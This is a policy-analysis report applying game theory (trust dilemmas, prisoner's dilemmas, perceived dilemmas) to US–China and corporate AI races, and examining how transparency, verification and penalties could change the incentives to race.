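# Real and Perceived Dilemmas in AI Races: What Transparency and Verification Can Resolve

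## What makes a racing dilemma real or perceived

A security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less secure, so the other responds in kind. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why states that do not want a war still arm against each other. It also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments build increasingly capable systems partly because they expect their rivals to do the same. Some rivals race because each would gain by racing alone, and others race only because each wrongly believes that the other would gain by racing alone. The two kinds of race look the same from outside, but they respond differently to a credible promise to stop. Such a promise can end a race that rests on a mistaken belief, while a side that wants to win alone will see its rival's promise only as a chance to get ahead.

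John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced the security dilemma to groups living alongside each other with no authority above them, a condition he found in most periods of history. Each group has to worry about attack or domination, so it acquires power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power, even if none of them is an aggressor.

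*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares states with householders to explain why the dilemma is so hard to escape. A householder can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without alarming law-abiding neighbors. States seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended. Some AI capabilities also serve both defense and attack. A model that can find flaws in a government's own software for engineers to repair can usually find flaws in a rival's software too, and the rival cannot tell from the capability alone which use the government intends.

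### Companies and states

A company holds back when it gives up speed, for example by finishing safety tests before a release even though a competitor will ship sooner, postponing a larger training run, or moving researchers and computing power from new capabilities to safety work. A state holds back when it chooses to advance AI more slowly than its money and authority would allow. It might cap the computing power that developers on its territory may use for one training run, or keep AI out of certain weapons. Both can hold back on one thing while racing on another, so anyone who claims that a rival is racing needs to specify what it is racing on.

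Herz's condition, the absence of a higher authority, describes states well but companies only in part, because a government can impose the same limit on every developer within its borders, though not on those outside them.

Their vulnerability differs too. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that international life is less brutal than it might be because states are hard to destroy. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does. A company that depends on investors' confidence may have much less time. If it expects to fail after one lost product generation, it may race even against a competitor it mostly trusts.

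### The two payoff tables

Game theory makes the difference between the two races precise. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs, with A's first and B's second. Each payoff includes everything a side cares about in an outcome, such as money, power and safety.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
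|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the trust dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A's best reply is therefore to do whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This makes two outcomes equilibria, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. In the first, both hold back and get 10 each, and in the second, both race and get 1 each. (There is also an equilibrium in which both sides randomise, but it matters little here.) Both sides prefer the first outcome but can still end up in the second. The trust threshold is how confident A must be that B will hold back before holding back becomes A's better choice. It depends on the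 sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

Game theorists also call the trust dilemma an assurance game or a stag hunt. The second name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but who lose it if one runs after a rabbit. Jervis pointed out that a hunter might run because he suspects another is unreliable, even if he isn't greedy himself. If he voices that suspicion, he gives the others a reason to suspect him.

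In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 12 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is that both race and get 1, although each would get 10 if both held back. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still race. With these numbers, it would have slightly more reason to, because racing gains it 2 if B holds back and 1 if B races.

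The tables differ only in the payoff for racing against a restrained rival, which is 2 in one and 12 in the other. In AI, that payoff depends a good deal on beliefs about the technology. A developer who expects a rushed system to fail badly, with much of the damage falling on its builder, will place a low value on leading alone. One who expects a lead to bring lasting market control or military superiority will place a high value on it. Two well-informed people can therefore disagree about which table fits a race even if they agree about the rival's character.

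Policymakers do reason this way, and they sometimes leave out one of the possible outcomes. Jervis reproduced a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build but, as Jervis noted, never mentioned the possibility that neither would, which is the outcome worth 10 in both tables above.

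The tables describe a single choice, but rivals often choose repeatedly. If A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and each answers a betrayal by racing from then on, a side that betrays gains 2 once and loses 9 in every later round, so restraint can become worthwhile. This works only if each side can see what the other did. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), a survey of economic models of conflict, describes it as a basic lesson of the repeated game that cooperation depends on how precisely the players can monitor each other and how much they value the future. If one side expects to win the race for good in a single round, it expects no later rounds in which it could be punished.

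The figure for mutual racing is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks an unrestrained AI race would probably end in catastrophe for both sides would put it below 0, and then neither table applies. If the other numbers are those of the trust dilemma, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears. If they are those of the prisoner's dilemma, the game becomes Chicken, in which each side would still most like to race alone but does better to give way if its rival is committed to racing. Each side then tries to look committed, and being open about its willingness to hold back becomes a weakness. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) objects more broadly that both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of international conflict, partly because writers use them to blame anarchy for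 conflicts that may owe more to the aggressive intentions of governments. That is a good reason to choose between the tables based on evidence about each race, and to keep in mind that neither may fit.

### The perceptual dilemma

Each side in the tables knows the other's payoffs. The psychologist Scott Plous considered the case where the sides do not know them. In *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), he defined a perceptual dilemma as one in which both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome, both see disarming while the other arms as the worst outcome, and both believe that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

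The first two conditions are the preferences of the trust dilemma, and the third is a false belief about the rival's preferences. Each side has the payoffs in the first table but thinks its rival has those in the second. A would be content with 10 each. But A believes that B gets 12 by racing against a restrained opponent, so A expects B to race whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race. B reasons the same way. Both sides race, as each predicted the other would, and each gets 1.

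Plous used survey data from politicians to argue that, by the time he wrote, the perceptual dilemma described the nuclear arms race better than the prisoner's dilemma did. He accepted that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. If he was right, a rivalry can change from one game into the other while the weapons and speeches stay much the same.

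### Three cases

Races therefore fall into three cases, according to what the rivals want and what they have reason to believe.

When preferences conflict, at least one side would rather race even if its rival were certain to hold back. If this is true of both sides, the dilemma is real in the sense used here, but one such side is enough to produce a race. If A has the payoffs of the trust dilemma and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does, A's best reply is to race, and both get 1. Correct information about B would only confirm A's decision to race.

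When preferences are compatible but mistrust is justified, both sides would hold back if they could count on each other, but they lack the evidence to do so. A developer might sincerely intend to delay its next model but have broken a similar promise last year. Its competitor would have good reason to doubt the new promise, even though it is sincere. Sincere intentions can also change. Jervis stressed that decision makers cannot bind their successors, so even an accurate reading of a rival's intentions today is a limited guide to its later conduct.

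In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version of the security dilemma, each player is either a normal type, with trust-dilemma preferences, or a bad type that always takes the hostile action. If either player thinks it too likely that the other is bad, the only equilibrium is for both to take the hostile action, even if both are normal. Suppose everyone knows A is normal, but A thinks B is probably bad. A will race to protect itself, and B can foresee this, so B must race too. An AI developer with an impeccable reputation therefore still faces this problem until it trusts its competitor and the competitor knows that it does.

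A race is a perceived dilemma when preferences are compatible and beliefs are false, and Plous's three conditions describe this case. Some ordinary habits of mind can keep such a race going. Jervis cited a 1949 US Senate exchange about the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that only a would-be aggressor had anything to fear from the treaty, and that a nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, any objection is proof of guilt, so a frightened rival looks the same as an aggressive one. An AI company that thinks its own good intentions are obvious can make the same mistake about a competitor that speeds up in response.

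The boundary between justified mistrust and false belief is not sharp, since a reasonable belief can turn out to be wrong. The distinction also does not affect what the players do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that their analysis is the same whether their measure of mistrust represents the true chance that a player is bad or the chance the opponent assigns to it for any reason. But the distinction does affect the remedy. A side with good grounds for doubt needs better evidence or different conduct from its rival, while a side that misreads the evidence it already has may misread new evidence too.

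Preferences and beliefs can also be hard to separate. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) points out that a state that wants only security may see a use for expansion once it faces a greedy rival, and its preferences then become those of a prisoner's dilemma. Glaser adds that some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that payoffs should stay fixed whatever the type of adversary. Fixed payoffs simplify the mathematics, but Glaser's observation seems closer to how governments talk. It also complicates the diagnosis, because a government may honestly report that it would race even if its rival paused, and mean only that it would never trust a pause by *that* rival. Its prisoner's dilemma would then depend on a belief that evidence might change.

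States can do harm either by overlooking a security dilemma or by assuming one that doesn't exist. Jervis thought two states that were satisfied with the status quo but unaware of the dilemma would probably end up in more conflict than their situation required. He also thought too much sensitivity to the dilemma had done harm. Partly because of their views about how the First World War began, the British were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and they followed a policy that would have suited a Germany without ambitions of conquest.

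### Two meanings of "real"

In this report, a *real* dilemma is a race with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, in which each side would race even if it were certain of the other's restraint. The word can mislead readers from international relations, where a security dilemma is genuine when both sides seek only security but threaten each other anyway. Randall Schweller, as Glaser reports, holds that once a greedy state is present there is no security dilemma, only an aggressor and its potential victims. Glaser disagrees. A race that Schweller would not call a security dilemma may therefore be a real dilemma in this sense, while what he would call a genuine security dilemma is a trust dilemma, often with false beliefs added.

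The literature uses the term "security dilemma" inconsistently. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reserve it for the trust-dilemma type of game and observe that some other authors apply it to prisoner's dilemmas. Jervis used both games to analyse it. The distinction still has practical consequences. Glaser writes in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by building up military advantages and communicating resolve. The same measures can increase the fear that motivates an insecure state.

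### Transparency and verification

Transparency means sharing information about intentions, capabilities or safety. Verification means checking that information in ways the discloser cannot easily falsify. For example, a company is transparent when it publishes the results of its safety tests, and an outside assessor can verify those results by rerunning the tests on the model the company actually uses.

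An unverified statement still has some value, as an episode from the Cuban missile crisis shows. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev signalled in 1962 that he was willing to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also assured President Kennedy that the Soviet leadership was "of sound mind" and understood that it could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis cites this as an attempt at reassurance, because if the Soviet Union had no hope of winning by a first strike, the United States had no need to strike first in self-defence. The message proved nothing about Soviet intentions, since a leader preparing an attack would also have had good reason to send it.

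Yet Kennedy had reason to give the claim some weight. He could compare it with what his own officials knew about the two arsenals. It also came with an offer to remove the missiles, which the United States could watch for. The admission was also risky because, as Jervis warned about reassurance in general, a side that seems to have little choice but to cooperate invites its rival to demand more. A bluffer would have been less willing to take that risk, so the admission was better evidence than a risk-free assurance of goodwill.

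Verification helps most when each side is already willing to cooperate if it expects the other to. Jervis wrote that inspection can ease the security dilemma under this condition. He added that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a rival will not later develop aggressive aims and the means to pursue them. But inspection can relieve the immediate worry and give warning of a change, which may be enough to make restraint worth trying now.

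## Finding out which dilemma the rivals are in

Anyone who proposes verification needs to know whether these particular rivals would hold back if they expected each other to. Their racing does not show whether they would, because racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both tables above. The answer depends on what each side would do if it were sure that the other had stopped, and on what each believes the other would do in that position.

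### From preferences to conduct

The first step is to find out how each side ranks four outcomes: both hold back, it races alone, its rival races alone, and both race. Four of the possible rankings come up often enough to have names.

| Best | Second | Third | Worst | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Rival races alone | Trust dilemma |
| It races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Rival races alone | Prisoner's dilemma |
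| It races alone | Both hold back | Rival races alone | Both race | Chicken |
| It races alone | Both race | Both hold back | Rival races alone | Deadlock |

In Deadlock, a side prefers an open race to a mutual halt, perhaps because it is confident of winning. It would not want any agreement to slow down, no matter how well the other side could prove its compliance.

The trust dilemma differs from the other three in whether a side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Anyone asking a government about this preference has to specify that the rival has certainly stopped. Otherwise, the government may say it would keep racing only because it would not believe the rival had paused, as in Glaser's example.

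Which dilemma the rivals are in may also depend on whose preferences are counted. A president facing an election, a defence ministry and a company's investors can rank the same four outcomes differently, and the country or company will act on the ranking of whichever of them prevails. An analyst should therefore find out how the people who can order a pause rank the outcomes, and expect to revise that ranking when those people change.

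The second step is to write down the ranking that each side attributes to the other, and the third is to compare it with the other side's actual ranking. If each side wrongly believes the other wants to race alone, the race is a perceived dilemma, unless the evidence available to them justified their doubts. The comparison can also reveal the opposite error, in which A trusts a rival who would race alone. Better information would then start a race, or at least end A's restraint.

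People misreport their preferences, so the fourth step is to check the stated rankings against conduct. Conduct is good evidence when a side with a different ranking would have been unlikely to act the same way. A company that finishes a model ahead of its competitors and then spends two months testing it while they catch up has given up revenue that a company bent on leading would have taken. A company that learns its only close competitor has halted training, believes the news and speeds up has revealed a preference for racing alone. Buying more chips while everyone else does the same reveals almost nothing, since frightened and ambitious companies would both do it. A company may also delay a model because it doesn't work yet or because computing power has run short, so a delay is good evidence of restraint only when there is some evidence that the company could have gone faster.

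### The Senate survey and its critics

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tried something close to the first three steps on the nuclear arms race. To find out whether the two superpowers really shared the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, he surveyed the US Senate and surrogates who answered for the Soviet political elite. He also reviewed American and Soviet political declarations. He concluded that a perceptual dilemma might describe the arms race better, with each side seeing the payoffs differently and neither seeing them correctly.

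The American half of this finding is better supported than the Soviet half. Senators could report first-hand what they wanted, as well as what they thought Moscow wanted, while the surrogates could only report what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. The surrogates' answers were therefore outsiders' perceptions, and Plous suspected that perceptions of the other side were wrong. If the surrogates were too charitable to Soviet leaders, a real dilemma would have looked like a perceived one.

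The declarations do less to fix this than one might hope, because governments of every kind declare that they want peace and that their opponents are the obstacle. Senators have a similar reason to describe their own country as willing to disarm. All three sources could therefore overstate how peaceable the preferences are, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be. None of them shows whether a country would act on those preferences when doing so required a sacrifice.

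Researchers in Australia then put the question to third parties, surveying federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups. Respondents more often saw the superpowers' relationship as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma. The groups differed, but respondents often regarded both nations as aggressive and thought nuclear war was not unlikely.

The Australians were reporting how the superpowers looked to them, and two frightened states that both arm would look aggressive to an onlooker in either game, so their answers don't refute Plous. They do count against relying on self-description alone. Senators had more motive than Australians to think well of American intentions (though Australia was an American ally), and the Australians gave the less flattering answer. A better study of an AI race would question insiders on both sides, question outsiders separately,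 and then look for occasions when either side could have raced and didn't.

### The United States and China

An analyst applying this to the United States and China has to infer most of the rankings, since outsiders know little about what either leadership would say in private. The analyst starts with what each country seems to want from AI.

There is some evidence that the rivals want different things. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note signs that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, while China may be concentrating on spreading such models through its economy once they exist. A country that mainly wants its factories and hospitals to use AI has less to fear from coming second in development, provided it can still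 get good models.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that the dominant American view at the end of 2024 was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China. They distinguish this from a race to artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks). A government could pursue a general lead without racing to build superintelligence.

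However, influential people in both countries have described the same prize. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In China, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts, Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Wu's plan to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

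These statements come from an advisory commission and two company heads, so they are poor evidence of how a president or the Chinese Communist Party leadership would rank the four outcomes. They are better evidence about the second step. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates of a superintelligence project give China and Russia clear reason to worry, and a Chinese official who reads those advocates could reasonably conclude that the United States would rather race alone. An American official could draw the same conclusion about China from what Wu said.

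Government conduct is more informative than speeches but still ambiguous. Successive US administrations have restricted exports of critical technology and investment in strategic competitors, and Abraham and colleagues observe that China has launched similar measures. Export controls cost American firms sales, so they show that Washington cares about the lead, but they don't show why. A state might impose them because it wants to dominate or because it expects its rival to use any advantage it gets. An agreement to hold talks, like the AI dialogue between the two governments, requires so little of either government that it is consistent with every ranking in the table.

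The difficulty grows because outsiders can hardly tell military AI from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman use a scheme by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who classify dual-use technologies by how distinguishable their military and civilian uses are and how deeply they are integrated into military and civilian life. General-purpose AI does badly on both counts, because its military and civilian versions are nearly indistinguishable and both sectors will probably use it widely.

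This makes different aims less reassuring than they might otherwise be. Even if China did want AI mainly for its factories and ports, American analysts would see models planning the movement of goods, controlling machines and reading images at great scale, all of which an army could use. Chinese analysts would likewise see a lead in a system that can write software, and therefore attack it, even if the United States mainly wanted a frontier model to sell to offices. Each side has to infer the other's purpose from what it already believes, so someone who starts out suspicious can keep finding apparent confirmation for years.

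Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise. With current methods it would need the very largest data centres and chips that outsiders could identify as meant for AI, and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to train such systems across many scattered sites, or with much less computing power. For now, the largest training runs are therefore better evidence of a state's preferences than its AI policy as a whole. If either state slowed its own largest runs while it had the chips to continue, the other would learn more from that than from repeated reassurances about civilian intentions.

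Justified mistrust is the easiest diagnosis to defend on this evidence. Each side has reasonable grounds to fear the other, and the evidence for different aims is suggestive at best. A perceived dilemma in Plous's sense would also require that both leaderships prefer mutual restraint. These statements and policies don't establish that, nor do they establish that either leadership would keep racing against a rival that had certainly stopped.

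### Companies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) offers a more systematic way to examine companies. It defines cooperation as keeping investment in safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level, which a company can do while competing hard on everything else. The paper lists five factors that make cooperation more likely. Trust corresponds to a belief about the rival, and the other four each correspond to a number in the payoff tables.

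| Factor | Where it appears for A | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | A's confidence that B will hold back | Whether B has kept earlier promises about tests and delays |
| Shared Upside | The 10 for mutual restraint | Customers who pay more for safe systems; fewer accidents that discredit the whole industry |
| Low Exposure | The 0 for holding back alone | Whether A could survive a lost product generation |
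| Low Advantage | The 2 or 12 for racing alone | How long a lead lasts, and how easily customers can switch |
| Shared Downside | The 1 for mutual racing | Lawsuits, accidents and hasty regulation after a race |

Of the five factors, Shared Upside and Low Advantage matter most at this stage. They decide which game the companies are in, because they determine whether the payoff for mutual restraint, 10, is higher than the payoff for racing alone. If it isn't, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice in a single round. If it is, the other three factors determine how much trust a company needs. An analyst should therefore find out what a lead is worth before assessing whether the companies trust each other.

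Askell and colleagues are cautious about how much a company gains by being first. The first company to market can attract scarce researchers and data and make it hard for customers to leave. But a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets those advantages have been greater. They also doubt that the race has a finish line. If companies must compete perpetually to stay ahead, one that slips this year can recover, and competitors have many chances to reward or punish one another. But if progress came in a sudden leap, the winner might immediately be years ahead, and the contest would be closer to a single round.

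Close competition makes things worse because a small cut in safety work can then change who leads. The usual outside pressures for safety are also weak in AI. Drug companies profit from speed too, but regulation, liability and market forces make it expensive for them to sell unsafe drugs. AI customers often cannot judge how safe a system is, and its harms may fall on people who never bought it. Both facts raise the payoff for racing alone.

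The paper, written entirely by people who gave OpenAI as their affiliation, expresses the belief that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society. This testimony from inside the industry deserves some weight, though it has the same weakness as a senator's account of American intentions. The paper also acknowledges that it assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage and analyses the more pessimistic scenarios.

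Their later discussion of strategy names three beliefs that they think someone should correct, with quite different effects. The mistaken belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do is Plous's perceptual dilemma in a commercial setting. The belief that safety and security risks can be ignored is a mistake about the technology. It makes leading alone look better than it is, so a company that holds it really has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma for as long as the belief lasts. Reassuring that company about its competitors would not help, but a convincing demonstration of the risk might.

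The remaining mistake is an unwarranted focus on relative gains. In the trust-dilemma table, A gets 10 when both hold back and 2 when it races alone. But if A cares only about its lead over B, mutual restraint is worth 0, because the two are level, and racing alone is worth 2. A now prefers to race alone, although the payoffs in the table haven't changed. Executives who talk about AI only in terms of who is ahead may be reversing their own preferences in this way. This is one way that needlessly adversarial rhetoric could become self-fulfilling, as Askell and colleagues warn it can.

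### What the company leaders said

In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported pacing AI development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented. These positions don't show that four companies are in a trust dilemma and one is in a prisoner's dilemma.

A company could support a general slowdown in either game. In both tables A gets 10 if both hold back and only 1 if both race, so even a company that would cheat at the first opportunity has reason to want one. The leaders would need to say, credibly, that they would hold back even when they could get ahead by racing. They may also have commercial motives. A slowdown could preserve a leading company's position or give a follower time to catch up, and talk of responsibility appeals to regulators and employees.

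Zuckerberg's dissent is hardly more conclusive. He might want to race while the others hold back, but he might also think the danger is small, or suspect that the proposed pace would suit his competitors better than Meta. Whatever his motive, a company that would hold back only if all its serious competitors did now has a reason to doubt one of them, and that doubt may spread to companies that had been willing to hold back.

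Public statements have some value. Katzke and Futerman describe them as a relatively weak commitment device, since a player that breaks its word loses credibility. It loses more when the promise is specific enough for others to notice a breach. In 2018, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The pledge commits it to an action that a company determined to win would not take, but leaves OpenAI to decide which projects are value-aligned and what counts as close. A pledge to admit embedded evaluators would be better evidence once the evaluators were at work, because their presence would hurt a company with something to hide.

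### Where the formal arguments part

Some researchers have tried to settle the question by argument instead of by studying the rivals. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by advocates of an American race. One is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are well informed and reasonably rational, and care above all about survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

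A state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has reason to attack the project before it is finished, even at the risk of a wider war. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it if its builders lost control. The sudden jump in ability needed for such an advantage would leave them very little time to adapt their controls. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overturn their own country's political order. If mutual restraint avoids these dangers, each state should prefer it to racing alone, which makes the race a trust dilemma. The illustrative payoffs are the same as those in the trust-dilemma table above.

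A state that sees the danger might race anyway. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival will choose the 10% risk. If evidence lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build one from 20% to 5%, the same government would refrain, even though its preferences had not changed.

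The argument is strong against an advocate who claims to want only security, but weaker against one with other ambitions, because the assumption that states seek survival rather than expansion excludes much of what could make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Concentrated power also endangers the political order. That is a loss for the country's citizens, but a leader who expected to hold the power might see it as a benefit of winning.

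In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are more pessimistic because of the incentives firms face. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power grows, while the cost of having a person check the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify therefore widens. A firm that deploys agents without adequate checking saves money now, while the harm from undetected errors comes later and falls largely on others.

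Each firm then reasons as in a prisoner's dilemma. If it checks carefully and its competitors don't, it pays for the checking and still suffers from the damage they cause. Catalini and colleagues call it futile to try to slow automation, given the incentives across firms and nations. They propose liability rules that would make firms pay for the expected harm, which would change the payoffs directly.

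Abraham and colleagues show how a single model can produce both conclusions. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI, and the one that gets there first receives the larger reward. Acceleration improves a country's odds against a rival on the baseline path, but if either country accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' payoffs by a fixed amount. As an illustration, suppose the rewards are 100 for first place and 20 for second, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of winning. The model then gives one country the following expected payoffs.

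| Outcome | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |

The country prefers to accelerate alone if the cost is 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, but it prefers mutual restraint if the cost is 30, which makes the game a trust dilemma. The preference switches at a cost of 20 because a country gains 20, before the cost, by improving its odds from 50% to 75%. In general, the threshold is (0.5 − x) times the difference between the two rewards, where x is the chance that the baseline country still wins against an accelerating rival.

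The same study extends the model to many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. If those returns are higher on the baseline path, countries can sustain restraint even when the final prize would tempt one of them to accelerate. Restraint is easiest to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Once both sides think AGI is close, the final prize outweighs the smaller returns, so a race could become a prisoner's dilemma after years in which restraint was feasible.

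In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. Each of two states either races, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. A state that pauses can still win, but its chances are worse if its rival races. The model sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and expresses the harm from a catastrophe, C, on the same scale. It also includes the size of the winner's advantage, the gap in capability between the two states and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

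In the model, when two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the first threshold is a C of about 1.6. Below that, each state would race even if its rival paused, so the only stable outcome is that both race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, both would pause if they trusted each other, as in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8, because losing safely is less bad.

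A capability gap produces a fourth case, which the paper calls Subversion. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from an accident, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to win. In the earlier examples, both sides raced if even one preferred to race alone. Here the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard won't. More proof of the leader's restraint wouldn't change the laggard's choice, because the laggard is already counting on that restraint.

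The arguments diverge because they make different assumptions about how much of the harm from racing the racer expects to bear, compared with what it expects to gain by getting ahead. Katzke and Futerman assume the harm is nearly as large as the gain, because anything powerful enough to defeat a rival state could also ruin its maker. Catalini and colleagues assume the firm keeps the gain and passes most of the harm to others. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model included cumulative existential and systemic risks.

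Both sides could be right, because "the AI race" may include several races with different dilemmas. A company might be in a prisoner's dilemma over how carefully to check the agents it sells this year, where most failures are small and other people often bear the harm. The same company could be in a trust dilemma over a training run that its own staff think might end in disaster.

The models are less useful for telling a perceived dilemma from a real one. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and the same perceptions, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm a catastrophe would cause as an objective quantity. Neither model can represent a state that has misjudged its rival. The models do show which beliefs about the technology to ask about, and those beliefs can change.

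Roussel and colleagues think attitudes are shifting in favour of restraint. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration on frontier AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Much of this evidence concerns experts and the American public, and little concerns the Chinese leadership. Even for the United States, it does not show whether a president would consider a catastrophe more or less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

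## Calculating what a verified disclosure must change

Rivals with good reason to mistrust each other can stop racing without being certain that the other will too. Each needs only enough confidence in the other to give holding back a higher expected payoff than racing, and the payoff tables show how much confidence that takes.

Suppose an inspector confirms that B has stopped training its next model. The numbers in the table don't change, so A still gets 10 if both hold back and 0 if it holds back alone. But A now thinks B is more likely to hold back, which changes A's perceived payoffs, meaning what it expects to gain from each choice given its beliefs. Verification normally works this way.

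A penalty or a binding commitment changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose two companies are in the prisoner's dilemma, and their government fines any company that races, which lowers its payoff by 3 on the table's scale. If its rival holds back, a company now gets 9 from racing and 10 from holding back. If its rival races, it gets −2 from racing and 0 from holding back. Each company therefore does better by holding back, whatever it believes about the other.

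Katzke and Futerman draw the same distinction, and they doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs enough when survival is at stake. The United States and China have no government above them to fine them, so they depend on verification more than two companies in one country do. But a government can only fine companies for racing that it detects, so penalties need verification too.

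### The trust threshold

Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. In the trust dilemma, A gets 10 by holding back if B does too and 0 otherwise, so it expects 10p. If A races, it gets 2 when B holds back and 1 when B races, so it expects 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, which means p must be greater than 1/9, or about 11%. A can therefore do better by holding back even if it thinks B will probably race.

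The same calculation works for any trust dilemma. It uses what A loses by holding back when B races (here 1 − 0 = 1) and what A gains by holding back when B does too (here 10 − 2 = 8). The trust threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which here is 1/(1 + 8) = 1/9.

Katzke and Futerman point out that this critical probability is always below 1 and falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. They conclude that verification of a superintelligence agreement could be far from perfect and still suffice. But the critical probability also depends on the payoffs from racing alone and holding back alone. If racing alone were worth 9 rather than 2, the gap would be the same but the critical probability would rise to 1/2. If instead holding back alone were worth −100 rather than 0, it would rise to about 93%.

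That last case matters for their argument because they assume that the state left behind could be at the mercy of a rival with a decisive military advantage. They would presumably answer that a race is about as dangerous for everyone in it. If mutual racing were worth −99, the threshold would be back at 1/9. So the threshold depends heavily on how much worse it is to be the only one that held back than to be in the race, and a government would have to compare two disasters to estimate that difference.

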